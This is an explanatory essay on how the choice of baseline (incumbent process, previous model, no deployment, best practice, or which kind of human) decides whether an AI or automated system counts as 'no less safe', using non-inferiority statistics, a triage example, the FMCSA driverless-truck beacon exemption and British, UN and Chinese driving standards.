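# Choosing the baseline when an AI deployment is certified as no less safe

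## What does "no less safe" mean, and compared with what?

Regulators, hospitals and AI developers often allow a new system to be used if it is "no less safe" than a baseline, which is the process, system or state of the world they compare it with. Such comparisons are older than modern AI. Drug regulators accept evidence that a new medicine is not much worse than an established one, and French law requires a new tramway to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already running. AI companies now make similar comparisons, and often judge a model by how much it adds to existing risk.

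Asking that a system be "no less safe" is appealing because hardly anything people do is free of risk, and it would be odd to reject a system for failing a standard that nothing now in use can meet. But people who use the phrase often don't say what they are comparing the system with.

### A claim with four blanks

Suppose a health service wants to use an AI system for triage (sorting patients by urgency). Patients type in their symptoms, and the system sends them to an emergency department, to a doctor's appointment, or home with advice. The supplier says the service is no less safe. Nobody can yet judge whether this is true, because the claim doesn't specify the baseline, the harm that counts, the unit of exposure (per patient, per emergency or per year) or the margin, which is the largest loss of safety relative to the baseline that still counts as "no less safe".

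We can conclude little from a safety figure without a baseline, even an alarming one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers collected 960 responses to 60 clinician-written cases under varied conditions. The tool rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. That may well be reason enough to keep it away from emergencies, but the figure compares the tool with the correct answers, and a nurse on the telephone or a parent with a search engine would also get some wrong.

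*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares AI systems with nurses, taking the physician's rating of each of about 1,500 patients as correct. Nurses matched that rating for 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0% (later models have since replaced both). ChatGPT 4o therefore did better than the nurse baseline and Grok 3 did worse. Both did worse if physicians are the baseline, and no system could do better than match them, because the study defines the physician's rating as correct.

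The choice of harm can likewise reverse a result. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with NHS 111 online, the symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service. Of five emergency cases, the symptom checker missed one, an acute glaucoma, while both AI systems caught all five. On the non-emergency cases, the symptom checker made no mistakes, but both AI systems rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. The AI systems therefore look safer if the harm counted is missed emergencies, and worse if it is needless trips to hospital. Five cases are far too few to certify anything. The measured rate of a single harm also depends on how that harm is defined. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the reviewers suspect that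 the low figure partly reflects a stricter definition, limited to cases of harm.

Problems with units of exposure are harder to notice. One study in that review found under-triage in 14 of 126 assessments, or 11%. This figure isn't comparable with the 52% for ChatGPT Health, which is a share of emergencies only. Where emergencies are rare, a system can miss half of them and still have a low error rate per assessment. A rate per assessment also doesn't account for volume. A free service that is as safe per use as a nurse line, but has ten times as many users, will make ten times as many mistakes. Whether that leaves the public worse off depends on what the extra users would have done otherwise.

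### The non-inferiority test

Medical statisticians have worked out what it takes to fill in the last blank, the margin. Write *d* for the risk with the new system minus the risk with the baseline, both in the same unit, so that a positive *d* means the new system is more dangerous. A trial yields an estimate of *d* and a 95% confidence interval around it, roughly the range of values that the data leave plausible. Write *M* for the margin. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft on which consultation closed in May 2026, distinguishes three findings. It states them for benefits, where more is better; for harms the signs turn round:

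- Superiority: the whole interval lies below 0. The new system is safer.
- Non-inferiority: the whole interval lies below *M*. The new system may be safer, equal or somewhat worse, but not worse by as much as the margin.
- Equivalence: the whole interval lies between −*M* and +*M*. The two differ by less than the margin in either direction.

"No less safe" is a claim of non-inferiority. The test starts from the assumption that the new system is too dangerous, and the evidence has to overturn it:

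Null hypothesis: *d* ≥ *M*
Alternative: *d* < *M*

The statistician rejects the null hypothesis when the upper bound of the confidence interval for *d* falls below *M*. If the true loss of safety equals the margin, a system will pass by chance about 2.5% of the time, and less often if the loss is larger.

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, describes the same test for a drug's effectiveness, not its safety. In one of its worked examples, the whole interval lies on the wrong side of zero but inside the margin, so the new drug passes even though the data show it is worse than the old one. "Non-inferior" therefore doesn't always mean "just as good". Likewise, a triage system that demonstrably misses more emergencies than the nurses do can still be non-inferior if the excess is smaller than *M*, because whoever set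 the margin had already decided to tolerate a loss of that size.

Setting the margin at zero turns the condition for non-inferiority into the condition for superiority, so a system exactly as safe as the baseline would fail 97.5% of the time, however large the trial. Showing statistically that a new system is "no less safe" therefore requires a positive margin, unless the system is actually safer.

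Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. For safety comparisons, the European Medicines Agency wants researchers to justify the margin clinically, for example as an acceptable increase in risk, and to fix it before they see the data. It also warns against choosing an arbitrary margin just because a trial of practical size could meet it. If no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, the researchers should admit that they cannot show what they set out to show. This advice will be hard to accept where the harm is rare, because small margins require large trials.

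A common shortcut is to run an ordinary test for a difference, find that the difference is "not significant", and conclude that the two options are equally safe. *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials* calls this inference inadmissible. An ordinary test assumes there is no difference, and it may fail to reject that assumption only because the study was small. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) give the example of a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800, so it had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the researchers themselves thought worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval allowed for a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage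 points.

The shortcut also rewards weak studies, because testing fewer patients widens the interval and makes a significant difference harder to detect. Under the non-inferiority test, a wide interval makes it harder for the supplier to pass, because its upper end is likely to cross the margin. The party that wants approval therefore bears the burden of proof, as a safety regulator would normally want.

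### Absolute and marginal risk

The quantity *d* is a marginal risk, meaning the difference in risk between the world with the system and the baseline. Absolute risk is the total, with no baseline subtracted. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report that frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, increasingly focus on marginal risk. They consider this sensible in general, mainly because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves little data for estimating their absolute probability. A comparison can still be informative when both absolute figures are uncertain.

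The triage service has a milder form of the same problem. Measuring its absolute risk would mean following up every patient and working out which injuries the advice had caused. Comparing it with nurses is easier, because a researcher needs only some nurses and a set of test cases. If the cases are harder than real life, they are harder for both the service and the nurses, so part of the error cancels out in the comparison.

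Marginal claims are so common in AI partly because developers often evaluate it against human or automated systems that were never formally certified, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Without a certified standard to meet, developers argue instead that the system is "no worse than baseline". Lee and colleagues think this gives AI safety arguments a weaker deductive basis than those in aviation or nuclear power. Their concern is justified, because a marginal claim inherits any flaws in its baseline. If the nurse line is dangerous, a triage system can be no less safe than the nurse line and still be dangerous.

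### Globally at least as good

French transport engineers have faced this problem for more than twenty years. Their principle, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), is an early and very general form of the "no less safe" claim. French official guidance uses the near-synonym GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. A decree of May 2003 applied the principle to guided public transport such as metros and tramways. An early guide from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, quotes the decree as requiring the overall safety of a new or modified system, for passengers, operating staff and third parties, to be at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of existing systems providing comparable services. *Décret 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) has a similar rule for new equipment on local passenger railways,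 and the transport code now extends the principle to automated road transport.

The word "globally" means that designers have some freedom in how they reach equivalent safety. Under STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the current guide for metros and tramways, a designer may offset a structural weakness with a gain elsewhere in the system, or with a stricter rule for maintenance or operation. However, hitting fewer pedestrians cannot offset a higher risk of derailment or fire, because accidents that hurt many people at once need separate treatment. Designers also may not count the safety gained when passengers give up their cars. That gain may be real, but STRMTG excludes it because counting it would lower the safety of future systems. A tramway could be much more dangerous than existing tramways and still pass because it was safer than driving.

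The guide also sets a minimum standard for the baseline. A new system does not qualify for operation just by matching an unsatisfactory one, and a reference system needs at least two years in service with a favourable record.

Unlike the non-inferiority test, GAMAB has no stated margin. STRMTG does not think a purely quantitative proof is appropriate for a whole transport system, with its many interacting parts. Designers instead show that they have followed recognised standards, compare the new system with a reference system, difference by difference, or analyse the risks directly. For automated road transport, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) also requires the reference system to be an automated road system, apart from components shared with other kinds of transport. A bus with a human driver will not normally qualify, a restriction that the phrase "existing level of safety" does not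 suggest. Where no acceptable reference exists, the designer has to analyse the risks directly, which is much closer to assessing absolute risk.

The idea is also used outside transport. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find it in the international risk-assessment standard IEC 31010, under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved equal or greater reductions elsewhere. They also find that frontier AI developers mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, without stating the total. If a new model is better at refusing to help hackers but manipulates users more, its developer has no agreed way to say whether it is globally at least as good as the old one.

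### The four main baselines

Four baselines recur across medicine, transport and AI. The table states each as a question about the triage service and gives a rule from another field that uses that baseline or one close to it.

| Baseline | Question about the triage service | A rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent process: the way the task is done now | Is it as safe as the nurses who sort patients today? | *Décret 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022*: new equipment must leave a railway line at least as safe overall as the existing level or comparable lines |
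| Previous model: an earlier version already accepted as safe | Is the new version as safe as the old one? | STRMTG: the reference for a modified automated road system may be that same system before the change, after two years of good service |
| No deployment: the world as it would be without the system | Are patients as safe as they would be if the service did not exist? | European Medicines Agency: researchers may compare a drug's safety with placebo or no treatment |
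| Best available practice: the safest way feasible today, common or not | Is it as safe as the best triage anyone can now provide? | International trial guidance quoted by the FDA: placebo is generally inappropriate where an available treatment prevents death or irreversible harm |

The last row is only a loose fit, because the trial guidance rules out a comparison with nothing when something effective exists but does not oblige researchers to choose the best treatment as the comparator. A related French rule for guided transport has, since 2017, required designers who start from the existing level of safety to take account of good practice as it evolves. This raises the baseline from what is already running towards what engineers now know how to build.

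AI rules use the same kinds of baseline. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes careful and competent human drivers as its standard, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a test for models similar to one already accepted as safe. Williams and colleagues list four baselines for frontier AI: human performance, the company's own previous model, the state of the world at an earlier date, and a competitor's model. The last two are versions of the no-deployment baseline, because each is a different view of what the world contains without the new model. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI models, for example by allowing only the tools available in 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes every model already released.

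Withholding a new system often leaves the old process in place, so people easily confuse the incumbent process with the no-deployment baseline. For the triage service, the two are the same only when the patient would otherwise have reached a nurse. At three in the morning, in a district with no night line, the patient would have searched the web, driven to hospital or gone back to bed.

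## How can one system pass against one baseline and fail against another?

Whether a regulator approves a triage service can depend on whether the baseline includes patients who would otherwise have gone back to bed without seeking care. In an invented example, a supplier tests a new triage model and finds 15 serious errors per 10,000 cases, with an upper confidence bound of 16. A serious error is any case in which a patient comes to serious harm that a better decision would have prevented, whether the model, a clinician or the patient made the decision. The regulator allows a margin of 10% of the baseline's error rate. The example also assumes that the baseline rates are known exactly and that each describes how the same group of users would fare under that baseline.

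| Baseline | Serious errors per 10,000 | Limit (baseline plus 10%) | Verdict on the new model (upper bound 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent process: clinicians | 20 | 22 | Pass |
| Previous model | 15 | 16.5 | Pass |
| No deployment | 14 | 15.4 | Fail |
| Best available practice | 10 | 11 | Fail |

The model, the trial and the margin rule are the same in every row. The supplier can truthfully advertise the service as no less safe than clinicians, even though nobody has shown that it is no less safe than having no service.

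The no-deployment figure is an average. In the example, 60% of users would otherwise do nothing, with 10 serious errors per 10,000, and 40% would see a clinician, with 20:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14

Doing nothing has a low error rate because the example assumes that these people mostly have minor complaints that clear up unaided, while any contact with a health service risks needless tests and drugs. If the model makes 15 serious errors per 10,000 users in both groups, for every 10,000 users it prevents two among the 4,000 who would have seen a clinician and adds three among the 6,000 who would have stayed at home. Comparing the model only with clinicians leaves out the three extra errors.

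### What would flip each verdict

With an upper bound of 16 errors per 10,000 and a 10% margin, the model passes against any baseline above about 14.5 errors per 10,000 (16 ÷ 1.1).

The system would still pass against clinicians even if the regulator dropped the margin and required an error rate 15% lower than theirs. To reverse that result, the regulator would have to find that clinicians make fewer than 14.5 errors per 10,000 instead of 20, perhaps by choosing a more careful group of them.

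The pass against the previous model is much less secure. The two models have the same estimated error rate, so the new one passes only because the margin leaves room for the uncertainty in the trial. A margin of 5% would put the limit at 15.75, and the model would fail. It would also fail if the supplier had found the same error rate in a trial 40% of the size, because the upper bound would then be about 16.6. (A run of such passes can also let small losses build up, the problem of baseline drift that a later section takes up.)

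The model narrowly fails against the no-deployment baseline. Its estimated rate of 15 is below the limit of 15.4, but the upper bound is above it. The model would pass if a trial about six and a half times as large found the same rate, or if the margin were 15%. The regulator could also revise its guess about what users would otherwise do. If 46% of them would have seen a clinician, rather than 40%, the baseline rises to 14.6 and the limit to about 16.1, and the model passes. The supplier therefore has an interest in a high estimate. The supplier could also offer the service only to people who already have an appointment with a clinician. For those users the no-deployment baseline is 20, and the same model passes easily.

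A larger trial would not help the model pass against best available practice, because its estimated rate is well above the limit of 11. The regulator would have to accept a margin of more than 60%, or the supplier would have to build a safer model.

### Percentage margins and safer baselines

When the margin is a percentage, a safer baseline makes the test harder because it lowers both the starting point and the permitted increase. A 10% margin allows two extra errors per 10,000 on a baseline of 20, but only one on a baseline of 10. If the regulator instead allowed 2.5 extra errors per 10,000 whatever the baseline, the limit against no deployment would be 16.5 and the model would pass. But a fixed allowance becomes very lax where harm is rare. Against a baseline of one error per 10,000, it would let the rate more than triple.

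Percentages cause similar trouble when a regulator applies one margin to several harms. A 10% margin allows 4,000 more deaths a year from a harm that kills 40,000 people annually, but only one more from a harm that kills ten. The rule treats these increases as equal, though few people would consider them so.

One remedy is to set an absolute limit on the probability of a given harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes such limits in other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

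Koessler and colleagues also suggest a marginal version for AI, in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Elsewhere they imagine a company accepting "a 0.01% increase" in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, which is ambiguous. If it means 0.01 percentage points, the extra probability is one in 10,000. If it means 0.01% of an existing risk of, say, one in 1,000, the extra probability is one in ten million, a thousand times smaller. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to apply any such number mechanically, so for now they would use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards.

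### How many cases a comparison needs

The choice of baseline also affects how much evidence a supplier must collect. The example assumed the baseline rates were known, but a trial usually has to measure the baseline too, with one group of patients (an arm) using the new system and another using the old one. The two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each arm has *n* cases.

When errors are rare, the number of errors in an arm varies by chance with a variance roughly equal to its average, *np*. The observed rate then has a variance of *p*/*n*, and the difference between the two observed rates has a variance of (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation in that difference, is the square root:

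SE = √((*p*₁ + *p*₂) / *n*)

The upper confidence bound, which has to fall below the margin *M*, is the observed difference plus *z*_α × SE. For a one-sided error of 2.5%, *z*_α is 1.96. The observed difference also varies by chance. If the two systems are in truth equally safe, it will fall below *z*_β × SE with a probability of 90% when *z*_β is 1.28. A supplier who wants a 90% chance of passing (statisticians call this the power of the trial) therefore needs (*z*_α + *z*_β) × SE to be no larger than *M*. Solving for *n* gives:

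*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / *M*²

The first factor is about 10.5. With both rates at 20 per 10,000 and a 10% margin, *M* is 2 per 10,000:

*n* = 10.5 × 0.004 / 0.0002² ≈ 1.05 million cases per arm

With both rates at 10 per 10,000, *M* falls to 1 per 10,000 and *n* rises to about 2.1 million, so halving the error rate to be matched doubles the size of the trial. Halving the margin quadruples it, so a 5% margin with both rates at 20 per 10,000 would take 4.2 million cases per arm.

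A trial needs far fewer cases when the system is actually safer than the baseline, because the true difference in risk, *d*, is further from the margin. That distance replaces *M* in the formula. If the triage model's true rate is 15 per 10,000 and the clinicians' is 20, the distance is 2 + 5 = 7 per 10,000, and about 75,000 cases per arm are enough. A supplier who can choose the baseline therefore has two reasons to prefer a dangerous incumbent, since it is easier to beat and the trial needs fewer cases.

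For very rare harms, the testers may see no failures at all. They can still draw a conclusion, using what statisticians call the rule of three. If each trial independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5% when *np* equals −ln 0.05, or almost exactly 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. (This is a one-sided error of 5%, looser than the 2.5% used above.)

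Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their baseline was the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles:

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

The cars would have to drive all 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. If the regulator instead chose a baseline with half the death rate, such as especially safe drivers, the cars would have to drive 550 million miles without a death. Studies of crash rates in fleets already on the road, which a later section covers, can require fewer miles because they count crashes that are more common than fatal ones.

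### Warning triangles for trucks without drivers

US trucking law contains a "no less safe" test, and a dispute under it ran from 2023 to 2026. When a truck stops on a highway for any reason other than traffic, its driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, place warning devices in front of and behind the truck, typically three reflective triangles. A driverless truck has nobody on board to place them. The self-driving vehicle developers Waymo and Aurora asked for a five-year exemption to let these trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead of the warning devices. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, or FMCSA (2023), which regulates truck safety, published the request in March 2023.

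The law allows an exemption only if it would likely achieve a level of safety at least equal to the level "achieved absent such exemption", which sounds like a no-deployment baseline. Waymo and Aurora told the regulator, FMCSA, that without an exemption the rules would impede the use of trucks with no human on board, and that the alternatives were needlessly expensive. So without the exemption, human drivers would presumably keep hauling much of the freight. A full comparison would therefore include every kind of crash those drivers have, and the danger they face when they walk along a highway carrying warning triangles. FMCSA mostly made a narrower comparison, between beacons and triangles as ways of warning passing motorists.

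The applicants submitted two studies. In the first, which Waymo sponsored, 48 people drove around a test track in Virginia and came upon a stopped truck. In the second, Aurora parked a truck beside a Texas interstate and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded. Overall, motorists responded slightly more often to beacons than to triangles.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024) gives the agency's reasons for refusing the exemption in December 2024. The applicants had asked for it to cover every operator of driverless trucks in the country and to allow any beacon "configuration of similar effectiveness". Aurora had tested beacons for only about 64 minutes, and in five of eight combinations of road shape and lighting, motorists had responded to them less often than to triangles. The agency was particularly worried about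 curves, because a driver can place triangles well behind the truck, where approaching motorists see them early, but a beacon stays on the cab. In daylight on the test track, 12 of 12 drivers noticed the truck just after a curve when it had triangles, compared with 9 of 12 when it had beacons.

Twelve drivers per group can't settle much in either direction. If the device made no difference and three of the 24 drivers missed the truck, all three would fall in the beacon group about 11% of the time. No driver in the triangle group missed the truck, but the true miss rate with triangles could still be as high as 22% (the one-sided 95% upper limit, from solving (1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05). The refusal was still reasonable, because the applicants had to show equivalence and had not done so.

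FMCSA also noticed that neither study had measured how motorists react to a stopped truck with no warning device. Motorists may have been reacting only to the large truck on the shoulder. If so, beacons and triangles would get similar responses even if both were useless, and the studies would have shown that the two devices were equivalent without showing whether either prevents crashes.

According to the trade site Truck Drivers US, Aurora sued, claiming the refusal was blocking progress in autonomous trucking. In October 2025 the agency granted a three-month waiver, a more limited permission under a similar safety test, and Aurora said it planned to drop the lawsuit. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) required trucks to run mainly on interstate highways and barred them from carrying passengers or hazardous materials. The beacons had to meet a brightness standard and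 have redundant power sources, and operators had five days to report any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been.

The waiver contains two baselines. Operators must notify the agency if the beacons are no longer likely to provide the level of safety "achieved absent this waiver", which is a counterfactual. The agency will end an operator's permission if safety falls below the level "maintained before it was granted", which is a past level. If highways became more dangerous for unrelated reasons, an operator could meet the first baseline and fail the second.

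The agency renewed the waiver three times in 2026. In its April letter, FMCSA (2026) explained why a request supported by the same two studies could now succeed. Interstates have few sharp curves or crests, and on straight roads the difference in motorists' responses was less than 0.4 per cent. The waiver also specified the beacons and required operators to identify themselves. These are good reasons to treat a narrow request differently from a broad one.

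The letter's treatment of the baseline is less convincing. FMCSA acknowledged "historically unresolved questions" about whether warning devices improve traffic safety at all. Without information on how much safety the existing rules provide, it concluded, the two studies reasonably supported a finding that motorists detect and respond to beacons at a similar rate to existing devices. In 2024, under the same legal baseline, the agency had counted the lack of a test with no device against the applicants. By 2026 it was accepting similar responses from motorists as evidence of equal safety, partly because nobody knew how much the triangles improved safety.

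Aurora then applied for a new five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026) describes its evidence, which consisted of the two old studies and a first waiver period in which 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles, with no collisions while they were stopped with the beacons on. The beacons are useful only while a truck is stopped, and they were on for a total of nearly ten hours. By the rule of three, ten hours without a crash rules out only a rate above about 0.3 crashes an hour, or one for every three hours and twenty minutes stopped. This bound is far too loose to distinguish a good beacon from a bad one. Aurora expected its fleet to grow from 109 trucks to possibly thousands over the five years, so better data should become available, but only after the approval.

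FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the decision drew both support and criticism from the trucking industry. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association had objected that the evidence covered too narrow a range of weather, light, traffic and roads. The exemption runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031 and covers Aurora and any other operator of equivalent trucks that notifies the agency and meets the conditions. The beacons must come on within five minutes, half the time drivers have to set out triangles.

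According to Cruz, the agency found that Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new conditions, ensured at least equivalent safety. The agency also pointed out that drivers would no longer have to get out and place triangles in traffic. In 2024 it had declined to credit that benefit because the applicants sought an exemption for trucks without drivers and had offered no data on trucks with drivers. Beacons provide the benefit only if the baseline is a truck whose driver would have to place the triangles, not a driverless truck assumed to have triangles around it already.

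## If the baseline is human, which human?

US trucking rules require drivers to set out warning triangles within ten minutes of stopping on the roadside. On a cold night, some drivers will take longer or won't do it at all. A regulator who compares a machine with "a human driver" therefore has to choose between a driver who follows the rules and the drivers actually on the road, and the two have different crash rates.

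At least four kinds of human can serve as the baseline. The average human represents everyone who does the task now, on good days and bad, so an average taken over drivers includes those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. This is the only one of the four that represents the incumbent process as it is. The unimpaired human is sober, awake and paying attention. The careful and competent human also has sound skills and habits, such as keeping a proper distance and slowing down near a school. The expert is far better at the task than most people, like a driving examiner or, for triage, a senior emergency physician.

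### How much the bad days matter

Suppose, in an invented example, that sober and attentive drivers crash 100 times per 100 million miles, that impaired or distracted drivers crash 1,000 times, and that 5% of all miles are of the impaired kind. The average is:

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 145

Drunk or distracted driving makes up a twentieth of all driving but accounts for about a third of crashes. An automated car that crashes 116 times per 100 million miles therefore crashes 20% less often than the average driver but 16% more often than a sober, attentive one. Its maker can truthfully advertise it as 20% safer than the average driver, although a customer who is always sober and attentive at the wheel would be safer driving themselves.

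The average rate is also much easier to measure. Police record many drunk-driving crashes, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. An analyst who removes the impaired drivers' crashes but leaves their miles in will get a rate of 95 in this example instead of 100, which is slightly too strict. Distraction makes the rate too lenient, because drivers seldom admit to looking at a phone and their crashes stay in the count. The analyst should keep crashes in which a drunk driver hit a sober one, since automated cars will encounter drunk drivers too.

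### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the British transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles to guide decisions on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that using these vehicles makes road safety in Great Britain better "than it would otherwise be". The Act thus combines an idealised human baseline with a no-deployment baseline, and it asks for an improvement on the second, not just equal safety.

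A fleet could meet either aim and miss the other. Automated taxis that drive as well as careful humans could make travel more dangerous overall if they draw most of their passengers from trains. A fleet that drives worse than a careful human could still make the roads safer if its customers would otherwise have driven home drunk.

In its consultation on the draft statement, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport explains how the government settled on this driver. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three possible standards before their joint report of January 2022:

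- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

All the respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The commissions recommended that ministers publish a standard. The government at the time proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56% of respondents to its own consultation supported and 39% opposed. In 2025 the department asked again whether the standard should be careful and competent or something higher.

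The June 2026 draft sets the baseline at a careful and competent driver. The department points out that this is already better than the average driver, and that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules and probably delay deployment and its safety benefits. It also objects that nobody has defined a higher standard. When respondents described a driver who was better than careful and competent, they named many of the behaviours that others had given for the careful and competent driver.

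The objection about definitions is weaker than it looks, because the department itself says that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. British criminal law defines careless driving as driving below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, but a court applies that test to one person's conduct on one occasion and does not need a crash rate. On a strict reading, a careful driver is never at fault for a crash, because causing one is a failure to be careful. A more forgiving reading allows occasional lapses, but nobody has said how many.

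### From a driver to ten principles

The department avoids this problem by describing the driver's behaviour. It drew five themes from the responses and public workshops: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and changing conditions. It then turned these into principles and added others that apply only to machines, for a total of ten.

Seven of the principles describe conduct that an examiner could observe. The vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather, behave predictably, and interact safely with vulnerable road users and with the emergency services. The eighth is that vehicles should improve road safety for everyone without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so a maker could not offset more injured cyclists with fewer injured passengers. The other two concern the limits within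 which a vehicle can drive itself and the territory its makers design it for.

The territory principle also contains the draft's clearest statement of which humans count. If a developer compares a vehicle with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This standard limits what the department can conclude from its own evidence. It cites the record of Waymo's robotaxis in the United States (a later section examines their crash rates), but accepts that the record suggests only that they do better than an average driver.

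The department argues that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer. The step from the vehicles' behaviour to the fleet's safety is doubtful. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because people who drive well for an hour mostly go on driving reasonably well. Nobody has the same experience of a new machine, which could drive well for the hour and still have a strange fault that the route did not expose. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of how developers report AI evaluations, warns more generally that constructs validated for humans may not apply to AI systems, nor those validated for one class of AI system to another.

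Some people suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance like that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The department decided against this because British deployments will be too small for some years to yield statistically significant results, collision rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble with their data. Crash statistics also come too late for a minister deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons, given how many miles it takes to compare rates of rare harms. But a crash rate will still be needed later, because the Act also requires the transport secretary to report every year on whether the fleet is meeting both aims.

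### Objections to the British standard

Some respondents thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low. They called it unambitious for such capable vehicles and feared it would reduce public acceptance. Industry respondents replied that a higher standard was neither realistic nor measurable. One respondent worried that overcautious automated cars would provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

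The department's public research gives some support to both sides. Participants in six workshops moderately favoured the standard, and liked it better once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver, but they often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. A separate report by DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

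The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed the reference to competent and careful driving in draft EU rules, but asked for regular reviews so that the required level becomes stricter over time. A fixed human baseline becomes stricter only if people drive better.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), calling it "a strong and sensible foundation". By early December the government had not published a final statement.

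### The UN and Chinese versions

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The British consultation quotes the draft regulation, which requires "as a general concept" that an automated system be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". The law firm Shoosmiths describes the adopted text similarly in *UN automated driving regulation*, and adds that the system must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users.

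China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, approved on 30 July, requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a 合格且专注驾驶人, a "qualified and attentive driver", who is driving. The system must also avoid unreasonable risk. The standard will apply from July 2027 to vehicles that can drive themselves under certain conditions, including those that still need a human ready to take over. Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reprints the industry ministry's announcement.

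| Rule | The human it names | Further condition | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British draft statement | "careful and competent human drivers" | Road safety better than it would otherwise be | Behaviour judged against ten principles |
| UN regulation | "a competent and careful human driver" | No unreasonable risk | Audited safety management, a safety case, tests and monitoring in service |
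| Chinese standard | "a qualified and attentive driver" | No unreasonable risk | Checks of the company and its safety file, then track, road and simulation tests by a third party |

News summaries of both the UN and Chinese rules left out half of the description of the human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) has "a competent human driver", omitting "careful", and Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 5)* (2026) has "a qualified human driver", omitting "attentive". Without those words, the baseline could include a driver who is texting, since that driver may well be competent and qualified.

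The British and Chinese wordings also differ a little. An attentive driver with a licence can still follow too closely, so the Chinese baseline, read literally, is closer to the unimpaired driver than to the careful one. But 合格 can mean "up to standard" as well as "qualified", and the announcement gives no crash rate that would show which is meant. The standard may also be only a starting point. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, lists a government plan from September under which automated vehicles should become substantially safer than human drivers.

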